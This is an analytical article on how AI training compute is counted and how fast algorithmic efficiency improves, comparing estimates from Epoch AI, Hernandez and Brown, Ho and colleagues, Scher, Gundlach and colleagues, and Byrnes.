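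When Epoch AI has almost no other information about a model, it can estimate the model's compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are both known, then uses them to infer a closed model's compute from its score. The documentation warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates are derived from that relationship. A forecaster who uses them this way will overestimate how well compute predicts capability.

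### One model, several totals

Even a developer with complete records has to decide which compute to count. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, so the decision hardly mattered. It matters now because developers also use large amounts of compute to generate synthetic training data with existing models and to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They also distil smaller models from larger ones, which is itself a source of capability.

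This example uses an invented model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and takes the other proportions from real models. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. For Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained with unusually heavy use of synthetic data, generating the data took about a quarter as much. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, took 3 per cent as much compute to train as its teacher. With these proportions, the invented model has 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^24 FLOP of data generation, and a teacher that took 2.67 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

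| What the total includes | Sum, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8 + 1.6 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| The same plus data generation | 8 + 1.6 + 2 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| The same plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 11.6 + 26.7 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| The same plus all of the teacher's training | 11.6 + 267 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

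The highest total is 35 times the lowest for the same hypothetical model. The AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which puts the model above the act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, counted only pre-training and post-training. By that count, the model would be below 10^25 FLOP and far below the order's own threshold of 10^26.

Epoch AI says that it follows the narrower rule too, although its database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Anyone who takes figures from the database needs to check which column they came from. Counting all of a teacher model's compute toward one student seems wrong if the teacher has ten students, but counting none of it leaves out computation that the student depended on.

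Omitting some compute does the most damage to a forecast when the omitted share changes over time. If the omitted part is always a third of the total, the measured growth rate is still correct. But suppose total compute grows fourfold a year while the counted share falls from 90 per cent to 25 per cent over three years. The counted part grows only 2.6-fold a year, and anyone who infers the compute multiplier from observed capability will attribute the missing factor of about 1.5 a year to better methods. The two errors cancel in the estimate of past effective compute, but they affect the projection, because the forecaster will expect the 1.5-fold growth to continue as long as researchers have ideas, when it depends on the supply of chips.

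### A better model from a smaller run

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. This is the clearest case so far of a model using less than its predecessor, and GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

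The explanation lies in post-training. Before about September 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason that made much more post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods can cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, OpenAI would spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training under the old approach, but could match that performance with $20 million and $2 million using the new methods. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and time while competitors were catching up or ahead.

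Effective compute can account for this as a fall in physical compute and a larger rise in the multiplier. But a forecaster who extended the trend in training compute would have been wrong about GPT-5, and one who ranked models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 first.

Counting only the final run also leaves out experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 9 billion in 2025. A forecaster's choice between counting the final run and counting the whole research budget can therefore determine whether compute appears to have fallen or risen.

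This may have been a temporary departure from the trend. In the 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If pre-training compute stays constant and post-training compute starts at 1 per cent of it, tenfold growth every four months makes the two equal after about eight months. Total compute only doubles in that time. The next tenfold increase in post-training compute multiplies the total by 5.5 and the one after that by about nine, so the developer needs that many times more chips or a run that many times longer. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The LessWrong comment's comparison with DeepSeek's model implies about 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, so the reported figures for Astra fit Epoch AI's expectation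 if the chips were Blackwells.

### Compute spent after training

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model, each time they answer. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent extra compute. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that a FLOP of reasoning training is worth far more than a FLOP of further pre-training. But o1 also thinks at length before it answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from extra inference compute.

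A developer can also use compute after training by having a model produce many answers and keeping the best, giving it whole books to consult, or connecting it to a search engine and tools for writing code. Hooker cites an estimate that a subset of such techniques brings gains of 5 to 20 times, none of which appears in training FLOP.

The amount of training compute a model needs depends on how much computation it can use when it runs. Cotra's neural-network anchors assume a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. If a model with a tenth of the required training could do the same work by making a hundred attempts at each task, the training requirement would be ten times lower, though each task would take more computation to run. A forecast of training compute therefore needs to include the computation allowed per task. Otherwise, two people can agree on the training total and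 still disagree about what the model can do.

### Hardware gains counted twice

The problems described so far mostly make the count of compute too low. Forecasters can also overestimate effective compute by counting the same improvement twice, once as additional compute and once as a better method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes two ways this can happen.

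In one of his cases, a company trains at 60 per cent utilisation and then buys more chips. Connecting so many chips creates new delays, and utilisation drops to 40 per cent until the engineers find a way to restore it. Suppose that the company doubled its number of chips. In units of the old cluster's peak rate, the useful computation is

before the purchase: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
after the purchase: 2 × 0.4 = 0.8
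after the repair: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

The company has twice the compute it started with. An outsider who multiplies the number of chips by a typical utilisation has already recorded the doubling. If the engineers report their repair as a compute multiplier of 1.5, and the outsider also applies that multiplier, effective compute appears to have tripled.

Lower-precision arithmetic leads to the same mistake. A chip can perform more operations per second if it stores each number with fewer bits, but engineers must adapt the training method so the coarser numbers don't harm the model. Byrnes imagines a new chip that makes training 1.3 times cheaper this way. The saving appears in the chip's specifications as more FLOP/s per dollar. If the company also counts it as algorithmic progress, the apparent gain is 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.7.

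Byrnes, who says he has never trained a large language model, guesses that double counting of this kind helps to explain an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that methods improve about fourfold a year. Amodei includes more efficient use of hardware among the gains he describes, but the passage Byrnes quotes has no breakdown of the figure. Byrnes also points out that some of these gains have a ceiling. Utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, so a company at 40 per cent can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from it, and a number can't have fewer than one bit. A forecast therefore shouldn't extend these gains as an exponential trend.

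Estimates based on cost are especially prone to double counting. Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. He attributes a factor of about 6 in this 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware. Anyone who uses the full 600 as a compute multiplier and also projects falling hardware prices counts that factor of 6 twice.

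The remedy is to define physical compute as the number of operations the chips perform, and to measure the multiplier with that number held fixed. Gains from restored utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic then count only as compute, not as part of the multiplier. The count is still imperfect because Epoch AI does not adjust for precision. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, so any harm from the lower precision reduces the multiplier.

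### Compute thresholds and other hardware measures

Hooker described several of these gaps in 2024, before reasoning models made them obvious. She also pointed out that one developer may release a model for others to train further, which makes the total compute hard to track. Many products combine several models, and no policy specified whether to add up their compute. She concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, and recommended thresholds that adjust each year to a percentile of newly released models, together with a risk index based on several measures.

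Part of her evidence is weaker against forecasts than against laws. She observes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. Effective compute can account for this through its multiplier, while a fixed legal threshold cannot. Parameter count is also only one of the two variables in 6 × N × D, so the comparison doesn't establish which model took more compute to train. Her points about computation missing from the count apply fully to forecasts.

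Epoch AI agreed in 2025 that training compute had become a worse proxy for capability, but argued that regulators can still use it to decide which models to examine more closely, because the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers who spend the most. Forecasters need a more precise proxy, because they have to predict how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute will be.

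The hardware is also becoming harder to describe in FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares two measures of all the AI chips sold. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI created the Inference Performance Index to measure the second. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Such work depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as its older H200, a much larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic rate.

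The index also has errors. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput the index predicted. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, since Nvidia's next generation of chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2.

In 2026, some hardware analysts proposed replacing the single measure with a separate model for each type of chip, which would track what limits the chip's design, manufacture and use. Groq's processors, for example, keep their memory on the chip, so shipment figures for the separate memory that GPUs use provide no information about them. The analysts expect GPUs to remain dominant until about 2028, so this approach would most help forecasts that extend further ahead. But a forecaster who replaces FLOP with several measures no longer has one number to multiply by the compute multiplier, and would have to work out how much additional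 arithmetic faster memory is equivalent to, which differs between training and inference.

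## Estimating how fast methods improve

Forecasters can count physical compute, at least roughly, but they have to infer the compute multiplier from results. Researchers have done this by retraining newer models until they match an old one, fitting an equation to the published results of many models, and tracking the least training compute needed to reach a given score. Their estimates run from less than twofold growth a year to almost sixtyfold, partly because the methods measure different things.

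Many of them report a halving time, the number of months T in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. The yearly growth h of the multiplier is then

h = 2^(12/T)

A halving time of 12 months means twofold growth a year, and one of three months means 16-fold growth.

### Retraining newer models to match an old one

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took as their target AlexNet, a neural network that set a new standard for classifying photographs in 2012. The two OpenAI researchers trained open-source versions of later image classifiers on ImageNet, the same collection of labelled pictures, and noted when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. They then calculated

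training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

EfficientNet-b0, a model from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as much computation per pass. The most efficient models from the years between lie close to a steady trend in which the compute needed halves about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year.

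This method lets researchers hold the task and the data fixed and count the operations themselves, but the result still depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much each training step changes a model, which alone often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four.

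The estimated rate also depends on the task. For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown calculated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They found faster rates for Go and Dota, but each of those estimates covers one research group's work over a year or less.

Hernandez and Brown thought that 44-fold was probably an underestimate. Only AlexNet's developers had tuned their model for that level of accuracy. More importantly, the measurement starts from AlexNet, so it omits the compute that methods from before 2012 would have needed to reach the same accuracy. As an example, they cite DQN, an early system for playing video games. Scaling up DQN until it played Go as well as DeepMind's later AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used. Nobody runs such experiments, so the data don't include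 these savings.

Cotra based her own estimate of the rate mainly on this paper. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she says she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model. She knew of only one other systematic study, from 2013, which mostly did not concern machine learning. Another researcher summarized that study's halving times as between 13 and 36 months.

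Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two to three years, or growth of about 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, and large groups of researchers can work directly on improving it. Nobody can work directly on a transformative model before one exists, so progress would have to come from innovations in other models that happen to carry over. Halving the compute required might also take separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but Hernandez and Brown's reasons for suspecting that they underestimated progress support a shorter halving time. Cotra expected many readers to want a different adjustment, and her choice greatly affected her forecast dates.

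### Fitting an equation to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided retraining by using published results. They built on an existing collection of 124 image classifiers and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. The compute part is

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(training FLOP)

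A later publication date and a larger training run both raise C. The ratio of their coefficients therefore gives the number of years after which better methods are worth a doubling of compute:

doubling time = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

Their estimates of 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year give a doubling time of 0.67 years, or eight months. When they repeated the fit on resampled data, the average was nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to 2.5-fold growth a year, with a range of 1.4- to 10-fold. Forecasters have used this figure well beyond vision. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a calculator for forecasts of transformative AI, takes it as the baseline and applies a separate adjustment for the difference between vision and other domains.

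Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text prediction. They collected results for more than 400 models, of which about 231, published between 2012 and 2023, came with enough information to use. They started from an established equation for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible part of the loss, written earlier as L₀. The second term is the error due to the limited size of the model, and the third is the error due to limited data. To represent progress, they assumed that each passing year has the same effect as enlarging both:

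N_eff = N × e^(p × (Y − Y₀))
D_eff = D × e^(q × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are the rates of progress that the fit has to find. The researchers put N_eff and D_eff into the loss equation in place of N and D. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q, and the doubling times combine as

1/T_compute = 1/T_parameters + 1/T_data

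If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute doubles every eight.

Ho and his colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7-fold growth a year, which Epoch AI rounds to threefold. Updated data left the central estimate unchanged but widened the interval for yearly growth from about 1.8–6.4-fold to 1.5–64-fold. The team used the same approach to estimate that a single innovation, the transformer design, was worth about seven times more compute, or nearly two years of average progress.

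Ho and colleagues (2024) calculate that, at these rates, better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Yet no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. They point out that early researchers probably never trained models on enough compute for such a comparison, but this also means that nobody has checked the 22,000-fold figure.

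A more basic difficulty is that compute and methods improved together. If each year's models have both larger training runs and better designs, it is hard to tell from the data how much of the progress came from each, and an equation in which compute accounts for more of it and methods for less may fit almost as well. The estimate also covers only pre-training, and it includes gains from better data along with gains from better algorithms.

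Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from methods. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, because a single benchmark soon becomes too easy to show long-run progress. They then used the equation

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is the capability gained from more compute with the methods unchanged, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in its Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the multiplier grew by

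e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year

Since k is in the exponent, a modest error in k has a large effect on the estimated growth rate. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and growth of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. Each family contains only four models, and the team could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. The team's intervals across the three families run from 1- to 50-fold. When they tracked the models with the best methods, which are not always the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

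### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

The third method measures how quickly the lowest amount of compute used to reach a chosen score falls, based on each model that set a new low. It needs no equation for how compute produces capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this method to models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

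The estimated rate varies with the score level. The compute needed fell 17-fold a year at levels 30 and 40, 26-fold at level 35, almost 30,000-fold at level 45 and twofold at level 50. The median across the levels is 16-fold a year. An average weighted by how much Scher trusted each level is 57-fold, which the title rounds to "60×". Leaving out level 45 would reduce that average to about 25-fold, so the median is the safer summary. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

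The extreme values come from annualising differences over very short periods. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less training compute. Taken literally, the pair implies a fivefold gain each month, or

5^12 ≈ 240 million-fold a year

Epoch AI doubts that this case reflects real progress in methods. xAI may have used a lot of compute for the capability it got. A short gap between models also magnifies errors in the compute estimates. Suppose that two models are equally efficient, but the estimate for one of them is wrong by a factor of three. The error creates a false trend of about 1.4-fold a year if the models appeared three years apart, and of more than 500,000-fold a year if they appeared one month apart. Several of Scher's levels have only a handful of record-setting models, all released within a few months of each other.

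A commenter on LessWrong argued that this spread of results showed the method was unreliable, and that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. When Scher recalculated without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim about the two models but not the broader doubt about the method. The commenter also thought the estimated rate was too high because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and because training compute omits the inference compute of reasoning models. Even so, the commenter predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about 13-fold over the next year, which Scher considered quite likely.

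They could agree because both were predicting catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Distillation speeds catch-up, and so does competitors' knowledge that the capability is possible. A forecaster who wants the date of a new capability needs the rate of progress at the frontier, which Scher says his post does not measure. The catch-up rate is more useful for predicting how soon smaller developers will match the leading ones.

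### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Method | Growth per year | Interval | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining | 1.7× | None given | Image classifiers, at AlexNet's accuracy |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Equation | 2.5× | 1.4–10× | Image classifiers, compute savings only |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Equation | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pre-training of language models, including better data |
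| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | Equation, with k from the Llama families | 6× | 1–50× | Mostly pre-training; leaves out models known to be distilled |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), simpler regression | Equation | 20× | 7–40× | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | Cheapest model | 10× | 2–400× | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model | 16× | 2–200× around a forecast of 20× | Catch-up, including post-training and distillation |

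The intervals are not strictly comparable. Scher's is an 80 per cent interval based on his own judgement, while most of the others are 95 per cent intervals from statistical fits. The range for the main 2025 estimate combines results for three families.

None of these figures fully covers post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they spend on it. According to Epoch AI, most estimates for that stage are for single innovations, at 5- to 30-fold each, and a one-off gain does not give a yearly rate. Anthropic has published an estimate of threefold a year, but calls it informal and does not explain it. Anson Ho, who led both of the language-model studies and wrote Epoch AI's review of this evidence, puts the growth for all of training at around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold. He says his answer might change from day to day.

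### When laboratories differ in quality

The 2024 equation assigns the same quality of methods to every model published on the same date, although some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. Parker Whitfill, who also estimates these rates, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The natural way to read this for exponential growth is to divide the exponent by nine, which turns threefold growth a year into 3^(1/9), or about 1.13-fold. Ho describes the objection as potentially devastating for his own paper.

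An invented example shows how the bias arises. Suppose methods everywhere improve threefold a year, and in one year a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP while a larger company trains one with 10^25. If the larger company's methods are three times worse, its effective compute is only 3.3 times that of the smaller one. An analyst who assumes equal methods will conclude that ten times more compute adds less capability than it really does. Each year's improvement in methods then appears equivalent to a larger increase in compute, and the analyst estimates it at 8.2-fold instead of threefold. If the larger company's methods are instead three times better, the analyst overestimates the effect of compute and the estimate falls to 2.1-fold.

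Epoch AI replies that different ways of estimating progress all point to severalfold growth a year, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. It also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This suggests growth of two- to fivefold a year.

Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. Scher and the 2025 study both depend on Epoch AI's compute estimates, so errors in them could affect both. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists Amodei's fourfold figure, which includes hardware efficiency, alongside Epoch AI's eight-month halving time for text prediction and a threefold rate that another group calculated from the prices of open models. These figures are close, but they measure different quantities, so they don't necessarily confirm each other.

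Better evidence that methods improve comes from work that does not assume equal laboratories. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated k within the Llama families, comparing only models from one developer with one recipe. This removes the confusion in the example above, and they still found about sixfold growth. The older translation result is also hard to reconcile with very slow progress. Growth of 1.13-fold a year would produce a 1.4-fold gain over three years, whereas Hernandez and Brown calculated a 61-fold gain. Whitfill himself, in a 2025 paper with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimated threefold growth a year, with an interval of 2- to 40-fold. His objection is therefore a strong reason to distrust any precise rate, but a weaker reason to think that methods hardly improve.

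### Easy tasks and the frontier

Hernandez and Brown's rate is the lowest in the table, probably in part because of their choice of target. Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted equation to calculate how the halving time changes with the accuracy a model has to reach. AlexNet labels about 63 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly on its first guess.

| Accuracy required | Halving time (months) |
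|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the same work, explains that an early model can reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, so the saving from newer methods looks moderate too. If the target is close to the best current performance, an early model might need almost unlimited compute to reach it, so newer methods appear to explain nearly all of the improvement. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's figure was too low because she took it from an easy task, while progress at the frontier is on hard ones.

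The evidence for this is less consistent than the table suggests. The halving time barely changes between 60 and 80 per cent, and most of the effect comes from the last row, which implies growth of about 250,000-fold a year. That figure reflects old methods close to their limit and would be useless for projecting a trend. Hernandez and Brown also tested a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 model ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet. Scher's rates do not rise steadily with the score either. The compute needed for a score of 10 fell 70-fold a year, faster than for a score of 40.

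The gap between an old and a new method can also depend on how much compute both are given, independently of the task's difficulty. Transformative AI is a harder target than anything in these datasets, so neither retraining models nor listing those that needed the least compute can measure how fast the compute required for it is falling. The forecaster has to extend a fitted equation beyond the models it was fitted to, or assume, as Cotra did, that a rate from easier tasks will carry over.

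## When the multiplier depends on scale, test and baseline

A single yearly rate for the multiplier implies that a better method saves the same fraction of compute for a developer with ten chips as for one with 100,000. Some methods do, but others save a larger fraction in larger training runs, so a rate measured over the past decade partly reflects how fast training runs grew.

### How the multiplier changes with compute

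Suppose that the removable part of the old method's loss falls with compute as a × C^(−p), and that of the new method as b × C^(−q). A developer trains the new method with compute C. The old method would need some other amount, C′, to reach the same loss:

a × C′^(−p) = b × C^(−q)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

m(C) = C′ / C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p equals q, C drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. The methods are then parallel lines on a log-log plot. If q is larger than p, the multiplier rises with compute, even if neither method has improved. A method whose multiplier changes with compute is a scale-dependent innovation.

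The best-studied example is the transformer, which replaced an older design for language models called the LSTM (long short-term memory network). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds. In the latest version of their paper, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The fitted exponents are about 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so

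q/p − 1 = 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39

and each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The transformer reaches the first of these losses with roughly 10^15 FLOP and the second with about 3 × 10^16. Extending the line to 10^23 FLOP gives a multiplier of about 10,000.

That number is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so 10^23 FLOP is almost six orders of magnitude beyond the data. An LSTM exponent of 0.070 would give 3,400, and one of 0.064 would give 33,000. The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26 for the two measured gaps, which lead to about 14,000.

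The multiplier also depends on which method uses the 10^23 FLOP. In the calculation above, the transformer does. If the LSTM uses 10^23 FLOP instead, a transformer can match it with about 1.3 × 10^20, and the multiplier is only about 760. Gundlach and colleagues define their multiplier by the old method's compute, whereas forecasters usually start from the new model's compute. Both conventions are legitimate, and they would give the same answer if the multiplier didn't change with scale.

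### Separate gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred in 2024 from published models. They began with ablation experiments, swapping or removing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They retuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) for every variant and measured how much compute each one needed to reach a total loss of 5.3.

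Most of the gains were small. Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW rule for updating parameters was 1.67 times as efficient as the simpler SGD. A newer way of encoding each token's position improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function improved it by a factor of 1.17. The usual schedules for lowering the learning rate during training differed in efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

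The usual assumption is that such gains multiply. To test this, the researchers built a "Retro Transformer" with four of its components returned to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern design should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it measured only 1.33 times as efficient. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

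Their explanation is that components are suited to one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swapped it in would overstate how much better the modern engine is. Similarly, removing a component from a modern transformer can hurt performance more than lacking that component did in the original design.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55 but still below it. Multiplying published gains is still risky. Epoch AI's estimates for single post-training innovations would produce enormous totals after only three or four multiplications, and nobody has published a measurement of their combined effect.

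### Two innovations behind most of the gain

The components add too little to account for the 22,000-fold gain, so the researchers trained the LSTM, the Retro Transformer and the modern transformer at a range of sizes and compared how their losses fell. The two transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the tested components give about the same multiplier at any scale. SGD and the Adam family of update rules also improved at about the same rate. Only the LSTM's curve had a clearly different slope.

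Gundlach and colleagues identified a second scale-dependent innovation by calculation. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put more of any increase in compute into parameters than into data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Gundlach's team took the 2022 result as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 advice. As compute grows, the waste first shrinks, because the old advice was about right for the scales that Kaplan's team had tested, and then increases. The multiplier therefore depends on scale even though no exponent changes. The calculation assumes that developers followed each recipe while it was current, which is unknown for many models.

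To reconstruct progress up to 2023, the researchers extended these curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the trend among notable models stood that year. They then added a factor of two, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models. Their results have changed as the paper went through revision:

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 division of compute | 725× | 352× |
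| Change to the 2022 division | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share from the first two rows | 89% | 88% |

The shares are calculated on the logarithm of the total gain because the gains in the table multiply together. Gundlach and colleagues also give the larger total in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The revision halved the total even though both measured gaps between LSTM and transformer rose slightly, so the result depends heavily on the extrapolation. In the researchers' sensitivity tests, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gain throughout these tests, so that conclusion is more robust than any of the totals.

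The main finding has some outside support. At 2017 compute levels, the extrapolation gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 60-fold and another group 20- to 50-fold. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. But several studies of other architectural changes found that exponents hardly changed.

The main weakness is the LSTM baseline, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or change how it varies with scale. Gundlach and colleagues saw a smaller case of this when they turned off dropout, a technique against overfitting that was standard for LSTMs, and one model's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They also ran no experiments on training data, tokenisers (the software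 that splits text into tokens) or post-training. And 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is well below the real frontier of the time. PaLM had used almost 200 times as much in 2022, so the extrapolation is even longer for the models that forecasters care about most.

### Growth along the compute path and at a fixed scale

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives an example of how this can mislead a forecaster. Suppose that a transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and for the next seven years only train larger ones. An analyst who attributes efficiency gains over time to better methods will find a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 1.4-fold a year, even though the methods did not change after the switch. Byrnes thinks that Epoch AI's eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of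 this kind.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, compares two figures from the paper's first version. Along the actual path of training compute from 2017 to 2025, the gain relative to an LSTM is 21,400-fold, a doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. According to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that led the work, the first figure assumes training runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025. The later revision would lower the first figure considerably. The second figure is also uncertain, because the same version of the paper elsewhere puts progress at 10^18 FLOP at only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

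Even the 155-fold gain comes mostly from replacing the LSTM. A developer who had already made that switch, and who works at a scale where the 2022 correction hardly matters, gets only a 2.6-fold gain from everything else in the table, or 17 per cent a year over six years. Byrnes allows for some tricks that the paper omits. He guesses that core learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, improved less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30 per cent a year. Neither figure includes better data, which may have contributed more.

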